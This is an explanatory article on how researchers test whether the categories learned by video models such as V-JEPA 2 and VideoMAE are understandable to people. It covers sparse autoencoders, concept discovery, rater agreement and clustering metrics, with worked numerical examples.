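# Whether people can understand the categories that video models learn

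## Video categories and what it means to understand one

A video model is a neural network that turns a clip, often a few seconds long, into numbers that other software can use, for instance to name an action, search an archive or plan a robot's movements. Two clips of people chopping onions may get nearly the same numbers, while a clip of a horse gets very different ones. A category here means any group of clips, or parts of clips, that a model treats alike.

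People name some categories before training. Many others have no name, so someone has to look at their members and work out whether they match a concept that people have. This matters in practice because a model can give the right answer for odd reasons. If a model labels a clip as showing that a hand has opened a jar, the label may depend on the hand and the lid, on the look of a kitchen, or on how far into a clip such moments usually occur.

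### Representations, backbones and training

A model encodes a clip, or part of one, as a list of numbers called a representation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) took eight-second clips filmed by people wearing cameras and passed 64 frames of each to V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA 2 divides the frames of each clip into 8,192 small blocks, each two frames deep, and encodes every block as 1,024 numbers. Tjitrahardja read off these representations without retraining the model. Researchers call a pretrained model used this way a backbone.

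In supervised training, people label the clips first, and the network changes until its output matches the labels. In self-supervised training there are no labels, and the task is made from the video itself. In early versions the network had to recover the order of frames, the direction of time or the frame rate, as Asano, Patrick and colleagues (2020) recount in *Labelling unlabelled videos from scratch with multi-modal self-supervision*. The dominant method now, according to *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026), is to hide blocks of the clip and have the network fill them in. VideoMAE reconstructs the hidden blocks themselves, whereas V-JEPA predicts only their representations. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that models of this family learn how the physical world moves without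 any captions.

### Labels, clusters and features

A label is a category that people have named. "Pushing [something] from left to right" is one of the 174 labels in Something-Something v2, a collection of some 220,000 clips of people handling objects. A model trained on the collection gives each new clip a score for every label and predicts the one with the highest score. People chose the labels first, and supervised training then produced a network whose answers fit them.

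A cluster is a group of clips that an algorithm put together without using labels. The usual method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of groups and shifts their centres until each clip's representation lies close to the centre of its own group. *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* (2019) introduced XDC, which clusters the sound and the picture of the same clips separately, then trains the picture network to predict the sound clusters and vice versa. One of the resulting picture clusters contained a lot of swimming (21% backstroke, 16% breaststroke and 10% butterfly). The researchers found this afterwards by comparing the clusters with human labels that XDC had never received.

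There is no single right way to cluster videos. Asano and colleagues point out that animal videos could be grouped equally well by species or by whether they were filmed indoors. Some clusters from their own method matched no human label but contained videos with similar background music.

A feature is a direction in a representation whose strength can be measured for any clip. The individual numbers in a representation are seldom interpretable, apparently because networks encode several patterns in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to separate these patterns. It represents the original numbers as a few active features out of many thousands, and it is trained to reconstruct the original from those few. Tjitrahardja's SAE turned the 1,024 numbers of each block into 16,384 possible features, with at most 32 active at once. The reconstruction captured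 about 71% of the variation in the original, so the features miss some of what the backbone encodes.

Feature 3610, the clearest case in that experiment, responds when a hand shifts its hold on a nearby object or repositions it. Tjitrahardja looked at the ten features that rose most around the moment an object starts to change, and reviewed five clips for each. Five features received a tentative description and five stayed ambiguous. No blinded raters checked the descriptions, so they are reasonable guesses at this stage. Features can also respond to the setting. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) found one that responds to flat surfaces whether people are holding, pushing, pouring or dropping things on them.

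### Five senses of "interpretable"

*Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. That leaves open how anyone would check. In practice researchers have meant at least five different things:

- People can recognise new members. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, showed people ten images from a cluster and then two new ones, and asked which of the two fitted.
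- People can describe the category well enough for someone else to find members. The same team ran the test again with a short written description in place of the ten images.
- People can point to what triggers it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, had people click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to respond.
- People agree with one another. Independent raters who look at the same material give the same answer.
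- People can predict what the model will do, for example that it will change its answer once the cup is out of the picture.

Both of the studies with human raters used still images, and neither tested whether its results carry over to clips.

A category can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a street, but few could describe it well enough to help a stranger recognise it. For one clustering method, when people were tested on the image clusters that overlapped least with existing labels, they picked the right image about 90% of the time after seeing examples and 78% of the time after reading a description. But Laina and colleagues found that for some clusters, a description such as "low quality photo" helped people more than a few examples of bad photographs.

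Colin and colleagues also found some individual features that people could locate but not describe, and others that they could describe but not locate. Across the six models, though, those whose features were easier to locate also had features that were easier to describe. Confidence is a poor guide to either ability. Raters felt surest about the features of DINOv2, an image model that came last of the six on both pointing and agreement between descriptions.

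Prediction is probably the most demanding of the five, and for video the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that remove categories from a model and measure how the output changes. Dokme and Vishwanath set SAE features to zero before passing them to a simple action classifier. Zeroing the ten features with the most weight lowered accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while zeroing ten random ones did not lower it. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, hid one grouping at a time inside a video model and saw little effect, because the network had enough redundancy to do without it. To rank the groupings by importance, they had to hide large random sets thousands of times and average the results. These experiments show what an output depends on, but neither tested people's predictions. The redundancy suggests that predicting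 would be hard, because someone could understand a grouping perfectly and still wrongly expect the answer to change when it is hidden.

A familiar category name can mislead, since a model may identify "swimming" by the pool. Kowal and colleagues examined what VideoMAE relied on most for the label "dropping something into something". The top grouping followed the object until it fell, and then the object together with its container. The second covered the container but not the object. The third covered the same region of the frame throughout the clip. The name therefore describes part of what the model relies on, at least in the 30 videos the team analysed.

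The names researchers give to features deserve the same suspicion. Tjitrahardja's paper uses the term "state-change features", and the features it describes do respond more strongly, on average, near the moment of change. But across clips, when a feature peaked was only weakly related to when the change happened. The strongest correlation for any feature was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two times always rise together.

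### What time adds

A single frame from a clip of someone pushing a cup from left to right shows a hand touching a cup, and the same frame could come from a push to the left. Someone naming the category from stills will probably write "hand with cup" and miss the direction that defines it. Speed and order cause the same difficulty. For example, putting a spoon into a jar and taking it out involve much the same frames in reverse.

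Stills have no sound. In one cluster that XDC built from audio alone, 70% of the clips showed people playing bagpipes, which anyone with the volume on would notice at once. XDC grouped scuba diving mainly with snorkeling when it clustered clips by sound, and with feeding fish when it clustered them by appearance. Neither grouping is a mistake, but a rater who watches muted clips can't hear what the clips in the sound cluster have in common.

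Models also differ in how much of this they pick up. *Fovea-JEPA* (2026) cites a comparison by Alrasheed and colleagues in which V-JEPA models were more sensitive to the direction of time than the other video models tested. A category that depends on the direction of time may therefore be more likely in some models than in others.

Kowal and colleagues note that it is unclear which concepts a video model might contain, and that labelling videos densely would be difficult even with a complete list. Features can also be hard to study because they are unstable over time. Standard SAEs process every block of a clip separately, so a feature can switch off while the scene barely changes. Dokme and Vishwanath measured how well each feature's strength in one frame predicted its strength in the next. For DINOv2, applied to video frame by frame, the correlation fell from 0.435 in the original representation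 to 0.277 after a standard SAE. They describe how a feature for a hand pushing an object might appear in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. A rater who saw only frame 4 would conclude that the feature had nothing to do with pushing.

### Chance level and agreement between raters

Scores from human raters mean little without a baseline. The baseline is the chance level, the score a rater would get without understanding the category. With two options it is 50% in theory, so 55% is a weak result and 95% is a strong one.

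The real chance level in a two-option test can be higher than 50%. In an older test for image models, people saw images that strongly activate a unit of the network and images that hardly activate it, and then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues repeated the test after replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Instead of the expected 50%, people scored 60.0% for one model, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32, presumably because they could still work out what the unit was not about and eliminate an option. ResNet-50 had looked easier to understand, at 83% against 80%, but measured from these baselines it scores lower, at 23 points above chance against about 26 for ViT-B/32. A video test with two options could have the same problem, and running a version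 with uninformative examples would show its real chance level.

Agreement between raters needs a correction for coincidence as well. The standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two answers would differ if they were assigned at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with two observers and ten items. We can treat the items as clips, with 1 meaning "belongs to the category" and 0 meaning "does not belong".

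Two observers, Meg and Owen, mark each of the ten clips 1 if they put it in the category and 0 if they don't. Meg chooses two clips and Owen chooses four, with one clip in common. They both leave out the same five clips. They differ on the other four, one chosen only by Meg and three only by Owen, so the observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.400. The expected disagreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) differ, which is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095. Meg and Owen agreed on six of the ten clips, but this is barely better than chance because five of those six matches were shared 0s, and 0 was the more common answer.

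An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value points to systematic disagreement. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture*, a study of people rating how others stand up from a chair, repeats the usual thresholds: below 0.67 the data may be too unreliable to draw conclusions from, from 0.67 up to 0.80 they may support tentative conclusions, and at 0.80 or above they may be reliable. It advises caution with these thresholds when one answer dominates.

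Raw agreement is an inadequate measure because it can be high for a rare category even when raters never agree on an example of it. Artstein describes a text of some 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 belong to the category being marked. Two annotators who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree that 98% of the text does not belong, but alpha would be about −0.01. The same problem arises when raters look for a rare behaviour in hours of footage.

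However, alpha doesn't take the correct answer into account. If every rater mistakes a swimming category for "blue water", they agree perfectly, regardless of what the model is responding to.

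## Getting a category out of a video model

Before people can rate a category, someone has to decide which part of the model counts as one category and find clips that show it. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that V-JEPA models have no decoder to turn representations back into pixels, so researchers have to infer what a representation encodes from the clips that produce it.

### Neurons, clusters or sparse features

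The easiest unit to obtain is a single neuron, which here means one of the numbers in a representation, because it needs no further training. Two teams studying the same model will also be looking at the same neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, for the early image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder for people to interpret than explanations based on principal components, which are directions that run across many neurons.

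Clusters are easy to show because a cluster is already a collection of clips or parts of clips. But the result depends on how many clusters someone chooses to make and which clips they include. Many clustering methods also put each item into only one cluster. A clip of a hand twisting the lid off a jar could reasonably go with other hands, other jars or other twisting movements, but these methods place it with only one of those groups.

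Sparse features avoid that restriction, since several can be active in the same block. But they require training a second network, which loses some of the original representation. The features also depend on the training run. Colin and colleagues trained two SAEs on each of their six image models, changing only the random seed, and looked for features that pointed in roughly the same direction in both. The share of features with a counterpart ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. When they kept only these reproducible features, the models' median pointing scores moved by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, so instability probably matters little for comparing whole models. It matters a lot for claims about a single feature, because that feature might not exist in the next run.

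*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with learned directions as units to show people, again with image models. It found that relying on neurons can hide differences between models, because some models mix concepts within neurons more than others. Nobody seems to have run this comparison with video clips.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

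A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, discusses three ways this can happen.

The best-known explanation is superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose that two neurons have to encode three concepts: "hand", "lid" and "water". The network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

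- hand = (1, 0)
- lid = (−0.5, 0.87)
- water = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now responds to all three concepts, so nobody could name it, but the concepts can still be recovered. If a clip contains only a hand, its representation is (1, 0). Its values along the three directions are 1 for hand and −0.5 for each of the others, and treating negative values as zero gives the right answer. If the clip contains a lid and water but no hand, lid and water both come out at half strength and hand comes out at zero. The scheme fails when all three appear together, because the directions add up to (0, 0), the same as for an empty clip. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

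A neuron can also be polysemantic when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. With two concepts and two neurons, the network might represent the concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, calls this a distributed representation and warns that people often confuse it with superposition.

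The remaining explanation is chance. A neuron's random initial weights may make it respond to several concepts, and training can leave it that way even if every concept could have had its own neuron. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, and that deeper layers of the image model InceptionV1 have a larger share of polysemantic neurons.

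Shi and colleagues also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the top-activating examples of random directions seemed to share a theme about as often as those of trained neurons. People are good at finding themes, so a theme in a handful of clips is weak evidence that the model has a matching category. Reviewers who name categories by looking at examples should also see examples from some random directions, without being told which ones are random.

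### Video Transformer Concept Discovery

Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), which Kowal and colleagues published in 2024, finds clusters of clip segments inside a transformer, a network built in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and pass information between the blocks of a clip. The team ran VTCD on 30 clips at a time and analysed every head in every layer.

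VTCD starts by cutting each clip's representation into about a dozen segments. A segment is a connected region that can extend through time, such as a cup moving across the frame. VTCD forms segments by grouping nearby blocks with similar representations, using a relative of k-means called SLIC, so the borders follow what the layer encodes. Earlier methods for images cut up the picture itself, by colour or into random crops. VTCD then averages the representation over each segment to get one list of numbers per segment.

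Next, the method clusters the segments from all 30 clips together. The algorithm searches for a small set of centres whose weighted combinations reproduce the segments' numbers as closely as possible. The usual technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, can't handle the negative numbers that transformers produce, so Kowal and colleagues used a variant that can. They call each resulting group a concept. One concept might consist of the segments that contain a hand, taken from many clips.

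Finally, VTCD ranks the concepts by importance. To get around the network's redundancy, the team hid large random sets of concepts, 4,000 times for most models. The importance of concept *i* is:

sᵢ = (1/K) × Σ [D(ỹ, y) − D(ŷₖ, y)], summed over the runs *k* that hide concept *i*

Here K is the number of runs, y is the correct answer, ỹ is the model's output with nothing hidden and ŷₖ is its output in run *k*. D measures performance, such as accuracy. A concept scores highly if performance tends to drop a lot in the runs that hide it. Two concepts that can substitute for each other can both score highly this way, since many of the random sets include both.

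Kowal and colleagues checked the ranking by removing concepts in order of importance and measuring how fast performance fell. On VideoMAE, their method's summary score was 0.094 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for an older method that used random crops and hid one concept at a time. Combining random crops with the new ranking gave 0.157, so both the segments and the ranking contributed to the improvement. They also used the ranking to remove the least important third of VideoMAE's attention heads, which raised accuracy on six labels for spilling and similar mishaps from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third.

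The team applied VTCD to four models: TCOW, which tracks objects even while they are hidden; VideoMAE trained with labels; VideoMAE trained without labels; and InternVideo, which learned from videos and images paired with text. The early layers mostly divided the clip by position in space and time. In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that followed individual objects, and all except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic videos, had concepts that followed hands. In the deep layers, three of the models, including the VideoMAE trained without labels, had a concept that picked out a container before an object dropped into it.

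To find concepts that all four models share, the researchers measured how far the regions overlapped, and kept only sets with an overlap above 15%. They found 40 matching sets, with an average overlap of 17.1%, against 0.6% for all possible sets. The cutoff guaranteed an average above 15%, so the existence of 40 such sets matters more than the difference between the averages.

A better check used TCOW's synthetic videos, where the exact position of every object is known. The best-matching concepts overlapped with the true containers by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% for TCOW's own output. For the object that TCOW was supposed to track, the overlap was only 19.2%, against 36.8% for the output. The concepts' scores are best cases, since the researchers picked the concepts by comparing them with the objects' known positions.

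VTCD's segments are compact, connected regions, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly for concepts that aren't in one place. A category such as "the camera shakes" or "the whole scene speeds up" would probably be split into pieces. Someone also has to set the compactness by hand for each model, and 30 clips are too few to reveal rare categories. The researchers named the concepts themselves after looking at the results.

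### The mathematics of a Top-K sparse autoencoder

The following equations are for the SAE that Tjitrahardja trained on V-JEPA 2. Let x be the 1,024 numbers that the backbone produces for one block. The SAE first standardises them, subtracting the mean μ of each number and dividing by its standard deviation σ, which gives x̃. Then it computes:

h = ReLU(Wₑx̃ + bₑ)

z = TopK(h)

x̂ = σ ⊙ (W_d z + b_d) + μ

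Wₑ is a table of weights with 16,384 rows, one for each feature. Multiplying it by x̃ and adding the constants bₑ gives every feature a score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the others to zero. Researchers use a feature's value in z to measure how strongly it responds.

The last line turns z back into 1,024 numbers. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature in the original representation, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of at most 32 directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication number by number, here by σ to undo the standardisation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between x and x̂.

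Nothing in these equations refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that recurring things in the world, such as hands and edges, are also the most economical way to describe a representation. This needs testing, because an SAE can score well on other measures even if it isn't true. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

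Dokme and Vishwanath ran a similar control on video. They froze the feature directions at random values and trained only the part that computes the strengths. The reconstruction captured 58% of the variation in clip averages, compared with 91% for learned directions, but a simple classifier identified the action about equally well from either set of features (19.6% against 19.7%). Good classification therefore doesn't show that the learned directions are meaningful.

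### The V-JEPA 2 audit

Tjitrahardja's study illustrates the whole procedure, from backbone to description. It used 5,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of video from body-worn cameras. Half of them show an object changing state, for instance in shape or texture, and annotators had marked the frame where the change begins. The SAE made ten training passes over 3,000 of the clips, which contain about 24.6 million blocks. The remaining 2,000 clips came from different source videos from those.

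Few features are active in any one block, but an average of 1,162 different ones were active somewhere in each clip. Listing them all would not help anyone understand the clip, so Tjitrahardja had to select some. For each feature he compared its average strength in a window of about 1.25 seconds around the start of the change with its average strength in the rest of the clip. The ten features with the largest positive difference went forward to review:

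| Feature | Difference in strength | Description after review |
|---|---|---|
| 4152 | 1.37 | Handling a nearby object or material |
| 14205 | 1.06 | Ambiguous |
| 3610 | 0.99 | Repositioning an object held in the hand |
| 12848 | 0.94 | Ambiguous |
| 12826 | 0.90 | Hand approaching before contact |
| 8617 | 0.90 | Ambiguous |
| 6641 | 0.86 | Hand applying force to an object or material |
| 13741 | 0.80 | Ambiguous |
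| 7348 | 0.77 | Ambiguous |
| 1013 | 0.69 | Moving a held object or tool downwards |

Features that responded strongly near the change were not easier to describe. The second feature on the list is ambiguous, while the last has one of the more specific descriptions. Several descriptions also overlap. For example, someone pushing a knife down through bread is handling a material, applying force and moving a tool downwards, so it's unclear whether a rater could tell those three features apart.

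The review also covered ten features that were weaker near the change than elsewhere. All they had in common was that the camera wearer was continuing an activity while little changed in view. Tjitrahardja treats this as an observation about context and gives the features no action or object name.

Each description rests on only five clips. If hand repositioning occurred in just 55% of the moments when feature 3610 peaks near a change, five clips out of five would still show it about one time in twenty. By the same standard, twenty out of twenty would raise the lower limit on the rate from 55% to 86%. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the reviewer wrote the description first and then checked it on new clips, whereas here the same clips suggested the description.

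The choice of clips is a bigger problem. For the ten features above, every clip had to contain a state change, and the feature had to peak inside the window around it. If feature 3610 also responds to a dog's tail or a swinging door, the review could not have revealed it. Hands are very common in this footage when an object changes, so a feature with no special connection to hands could easily have ended up with a description that mentions them. Tjitrahardja also mapped where feature 3610 peaked in the 64 clips with the strongest responses. The peaks clustered in the centre of the frame, where hands usually appear in such videos, but he notes that this pattern doesn't show where the hands actually were.

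A feature called "ambiguous" may still respond to something real that takes many forms, and five clips may be too few to show it.

The study found that the features preserve information about state changes. A simple classifier that used them scored 0.751 at telling clips with a change from clips without one, compared with 0.702 for the original representation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain may not come from the features, since the two classifiers were trained differently and the result comes from a single split of the data.

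### Features that flicker

Dokme and Vishwanath found that frame-to-frame correlation (lag-1 autocorrelation) in DINOv2's features fell from 0.435 to 0.277. This instability was widespread, with about 95% of the features below 0.3.

They trace the problem to the Top-K step. For example, an SAE might keep only two features per block. In one frame the scores are 5.0 for "table", 3.1 for "hand" and 3.0 for "sleeve", so it keeps "table" and "hand". In the next frame the light shifts slightly and "sleeve" rises to 3.2. The SAE then keeps "sleeve" and sets "hand" to zero, even though the hand is still there and its score is still 3.1.

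Smoothing the strengths afterwards doesn't work. The best method left the autocorrelation practically unchanged, at 0.280, and lowered accuracy at naming the action from 19.1% to 7.1%. The other two methods made the autocorrelation worse.

Dokme and Vishwanath changed the training instead. They added a contrastive loss, which is small when a block's features resemble those at the same position in the next frame more than they resemble the features of other blocks:

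L_temp = −log [exp(s₊/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)], averaged over blocks

Here s₊ is the similarity to the block at the same position in the next frame. The sum runs over all candidate blocks, including that block. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates the candidates. With τ = 0.1 and two other candidates that each have a similarity of 0.2, the loss is about 0.005 if s₊ is 0.8 and about 0.55 if s₊ is 0.3. Without the other candidates, the SAE could reduce the loss by giving every block the same features.

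The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus λ × L_temp, where λ sets the weight given to stability. This SAE allows only 64 active features per block, so a set that stays stable will usually reconstruct the block less well. The table gives the results on Something-Something v2. "Hierarchy" means that a fifth of the features also had to reconstruct the representation on their own.

| Version | Variation reconstructed (R²) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
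|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 representation | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive, same position in next frame | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive, neighbouring blocks in reading order | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Contrastive over time, with hierarchy | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for stability | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The contrastive loss alone restored little of the lost stability, and most of the improvement came from combining it with the hierarchy. The version tuned for stability is more stable than the original representation, but it reconstructs only 28% of the variation, so a description of its features would leave out most of what the backbone encodes.

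More stability isn't always better, either. The moment when a hand touches a cup is short, so a feature for it should switch on and off quickly. Training that favours steady features may well replace such categories with ones for tables and backgrounds. The experiments didn't test this.

The method also assumes that the same position in two consecutive frames shows the same thing, which is roughly true for the still cameras of Something-Something v2. On Kinetics-400, where the camera moves more, the standard SAE lowered action accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the contrastive version brought it back only to 30.5%. Footage from body-worn cameras would probably be even harder. The contrastive loss made almost no difference to accuracy for VideoMAE, which was already trained on video, so it is unclear how much V-JEPA 2 would gain from it.

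### Which categories to test

An SAE can have 16,384 features, and people can look at only a small share of them. The result depends on how researchers choose that share.

Random sampling is the natural way to estimate what proportion of a model's features people can understand, but raters would spend much of their time on features with little influence on the task. When Dokme and Vishwanath set 500 random features out of 6,144 to zero, the standard SAE's action accuracy fell only from 19.1% to 18.7%. Random sampling also makes models hard to compare, because the features drawn from each may deal with different things.

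Colin and colleagues sampled features by importance, selecting the three that contributed most to each model's prediction on each of 559 images, one per broad class of object. They used the same images for all six models. The same feature could be selected for more than one image, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for one of the supervised models. This method favours features that matter for the chosen task. Features that matter for naming objects in photographs may have little to do with movement, so a video study would need a task that depends on time. Colin and colleagues also left out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed some very general features that people might find hard to name.

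Sampling by strength means taking the features that respond most to an event of interest. It finds candidates efficiently, but Tjitrahardja reviewed only ten features, 0.06% of the total, and chose them because they responded near a state change. Five of them received descriptions, and we can infer very little from those about the other 16,374 features. Even if the ten had been a random sample, five out of ten would be compatible with anywhere from about 19% to 81% of all features being describable.

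Strength also affects which clips raters see. Top-activating clips show a feature at its clearest, but a feature that responds strongly to hands may also respond weakly to many other things. Showing raters clips from the whole range of strengths would reveal these weaker responses, although it would make the task harder and probably lower scores.

With a fixed budget, it's usually better to test many features a few times than a few features many times. Colin and colleagues checked this with human ratings of 80 neurons from DINOv2. The average from 30 neurons, with all their ratings, typically differed from the full result by 0.014, while the average from all 80, with one image and three ratings each, differed by 0.028. This applies to scores for a whole model. Checking whether feature 3610 responds to hands repositioning objects requires many ratings of that feature, on clips that weren't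 used to choose or describe it.

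## Comparing learned clusters with human labels

The easiest way to check whether a cluster matches a human concept is to compare it with labels people have already given to the same clips. This needs no new raters, and a program can score thousands of clusters in minutes. But the score depends on what the labels cover. If they record only the activity, a cluster of clips that share a place or a sound will look like a failure.

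### Four ways to score the same clusters

Suppose we have 50 clips of swimming and 50 of diving, with half of each filmed at indoor pools and half at outdoor ones. People label the clips only by activity. A model sorts them into four clusters of 25: indoor swimming, outdoor swimming, indoor diving and outdoor diving.

Purity is the share of clips that have the most common label in their cluster. Each of the four clusters contains a single activity, so purity is 100%. Some researchers take the unweighted average of each cluster's purity, so a cluster of five clips counts as much as one of 5,000.

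Matched accuracy allows each label only one cluster. An algorithm pairs clusters with labels so that as many clips as possible are in a matching pair, and all other clips count as errors. Here "swimming" and "diving" have two clusters each but can be paired with only one, so 50 of the 100 clips count as correct, or 50%.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a clip's cluster tells us about its label, and vice versa:

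NMI = MI(U, V) ÷ [½H(U) + ½H(V)]

U stands for the labels and V for the clusters. H is entropy, the uncertainty about which label or cluster a clip has. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally common clusters have 2 bits. MI, the mutual information, is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. Here it removes all the uncertainty, so MI is 1 bit and NMI is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

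The formula varies between papers. *Temporal Visual Semantics-Induced Human Motion Understanding with Large Language Models* (2025) divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies instead, which would give 0.71 for the same clusters. The V-measure, another common measure, equals the version that gives 0.67.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is based on pairs of clips. The labels and clusters agree about a pair if both put the two clips together or both keep them apart. Our 100 clips form 4,950 pairs, and there is agreement on 3,700 of them, a share of 0.747. Random clusters of the same sizes would reach 0.503 on average. ARI rescales the result so that this average becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1:

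ARI = (0.747 − 0.503) ÷ (1 − 0.503) = 0.49

Now suppose that the model forms only two clusters, one of indoor clips and one of outdoor clips. Each contains 25 clips of swimming and 25 of diving, so knowing a clip's cluster doesn't help us predict its activity. NMI is 0 and ARI is about −0.01, yet anyone who watched a few clips from each cluster could name the two clusters.

| Grouping | Purity | Matched accuracy | NMI | ARI |
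|---|---|---|---|---|
| By activity (2 clusters) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By activity and place (4 clusters) | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| By place (2 clusters) | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every clip on its own (100 clusters) | 100% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Matched accuracy is 50% in both the second and third rows, although the grouping in the second row separates the activities completely and the one in the third doesn't separate them at all. Purity is no use alone, since a model can reach 100% by putting every video in its own cluster, as in the last row. NMI is also above zero in that row because it isn't corrected for chance. Purity and NMI therefore both need a random baseline for comparison.

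### SeLaVi

*Labelling unlabelled videos* (Asano et al., 2020) introduced a method called SeLaVi and gave the first benchmark results for clustering several well-known video collections without labels. Newer models have since appeared, but these results still illustrate well how much depends on the labels.

SeLaVi trains a network and forms the clusters at the same time. It assigns every clip to a cluster, trains the network to predict the assignments, uses the network's predictions to make new assignments, and repeats. It fixes the sizes of the clusters in advance, because otherwise it could easily put every clip in the same cluster, and the network would then make no errors.

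Finding the best assignment is then an optimal transport problem, like shipping goods from factories to shops of limited capacity at the lowest total cost. Here, the total to minimize is the sum of −log p over all clips, where p is the probability that the network gives to the cluster a clip is put in. Suppose the network gives four clips probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for cluster A, and the remainder for cluster B. Without a limit on size, all four would go into A. If each cluster has to take two, putting the first two in A and the others in B gives the smallest sum.

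An earlier version of SeLaVi, for images, made all clusters the same size. SeLaVi accepts any set of cluster sizes because some human labels are much more common than others. In the experiments, though, the sizes followed a bell curve centred on the size that equal clusters would have.

SeLaVi treats the sound and the picture as two views of one clip. Image researchers often train a network to put a photograph and its mirror image in the same group, because mirroring doesn't change what the photograph shows. SeLaVi similarly trains one network on sound and another on pictures to predict the same cluster. The assignment step averages the two networks' log-probabilities, so a clip tends to go to a cluster that fits both its picture and its sound, whereas XDC clustered the two separately. SeLaVi also learns ten groupings in parallel, since no single grouping is the right one.

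The table shows results for two collections. VGG-Sound has about 200,000 YouTube clips with 309 labels, and Kinetics-400 has about 230,000 clips with 400 labels for human actions. The MIL-NCE model learned from instructional videos and their transcripts, and the supervised model learned from the Kinetics labels. All values are percentages.

| Method | VGG-Sound: NMI | Accuracy | Purity | Kinetics: NMI | Accuracy | Purity |
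|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 10.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| k-means on MIL-NCE | 48.5 | 22.0 | 32.9 | 48.9 | 23.5 | 33.7 |
| k-means on the supervised model | 46.5 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 70.5 | 54.9 | 62.2 |
| SeLaVi | 55.9 | 31.0 | 36.3 | 27.1 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

These figures come from the tables the team corrected after finding a bug in its code. The 55.9% for VGG-Sound is the NMI, although it is given as accuracy in the paper's text.

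SeLaVi did best on VGG-Sound, where its NMI was 52.8 with the picture alone and 47.5 with the sound alone, so both contribute. On Kinetics it did much worse than k-means on MIL-NCE. Asano and colleagues explain that the Kinetics labels describe visible actions and hardly depend on sound, whereas SeLaVi gives picture and sound equal weight. Besides the clusters of similar background music, it formed others around wind or screaming crowds, which the Kinetics labels don't record.

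The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that most of the clusters had a theme, because we would also expect a purity of 9.4% if many of them had none. SeLaVi matched MIL-NCE on Kinetics-Sound, a set of 34 Kinetics labels for actions that people can potentially both see and hear, with an NMI of 47.5 for each. This fits the explanation, although the task was also easier and SeLaVi started from a network trained on VGG-Sound.

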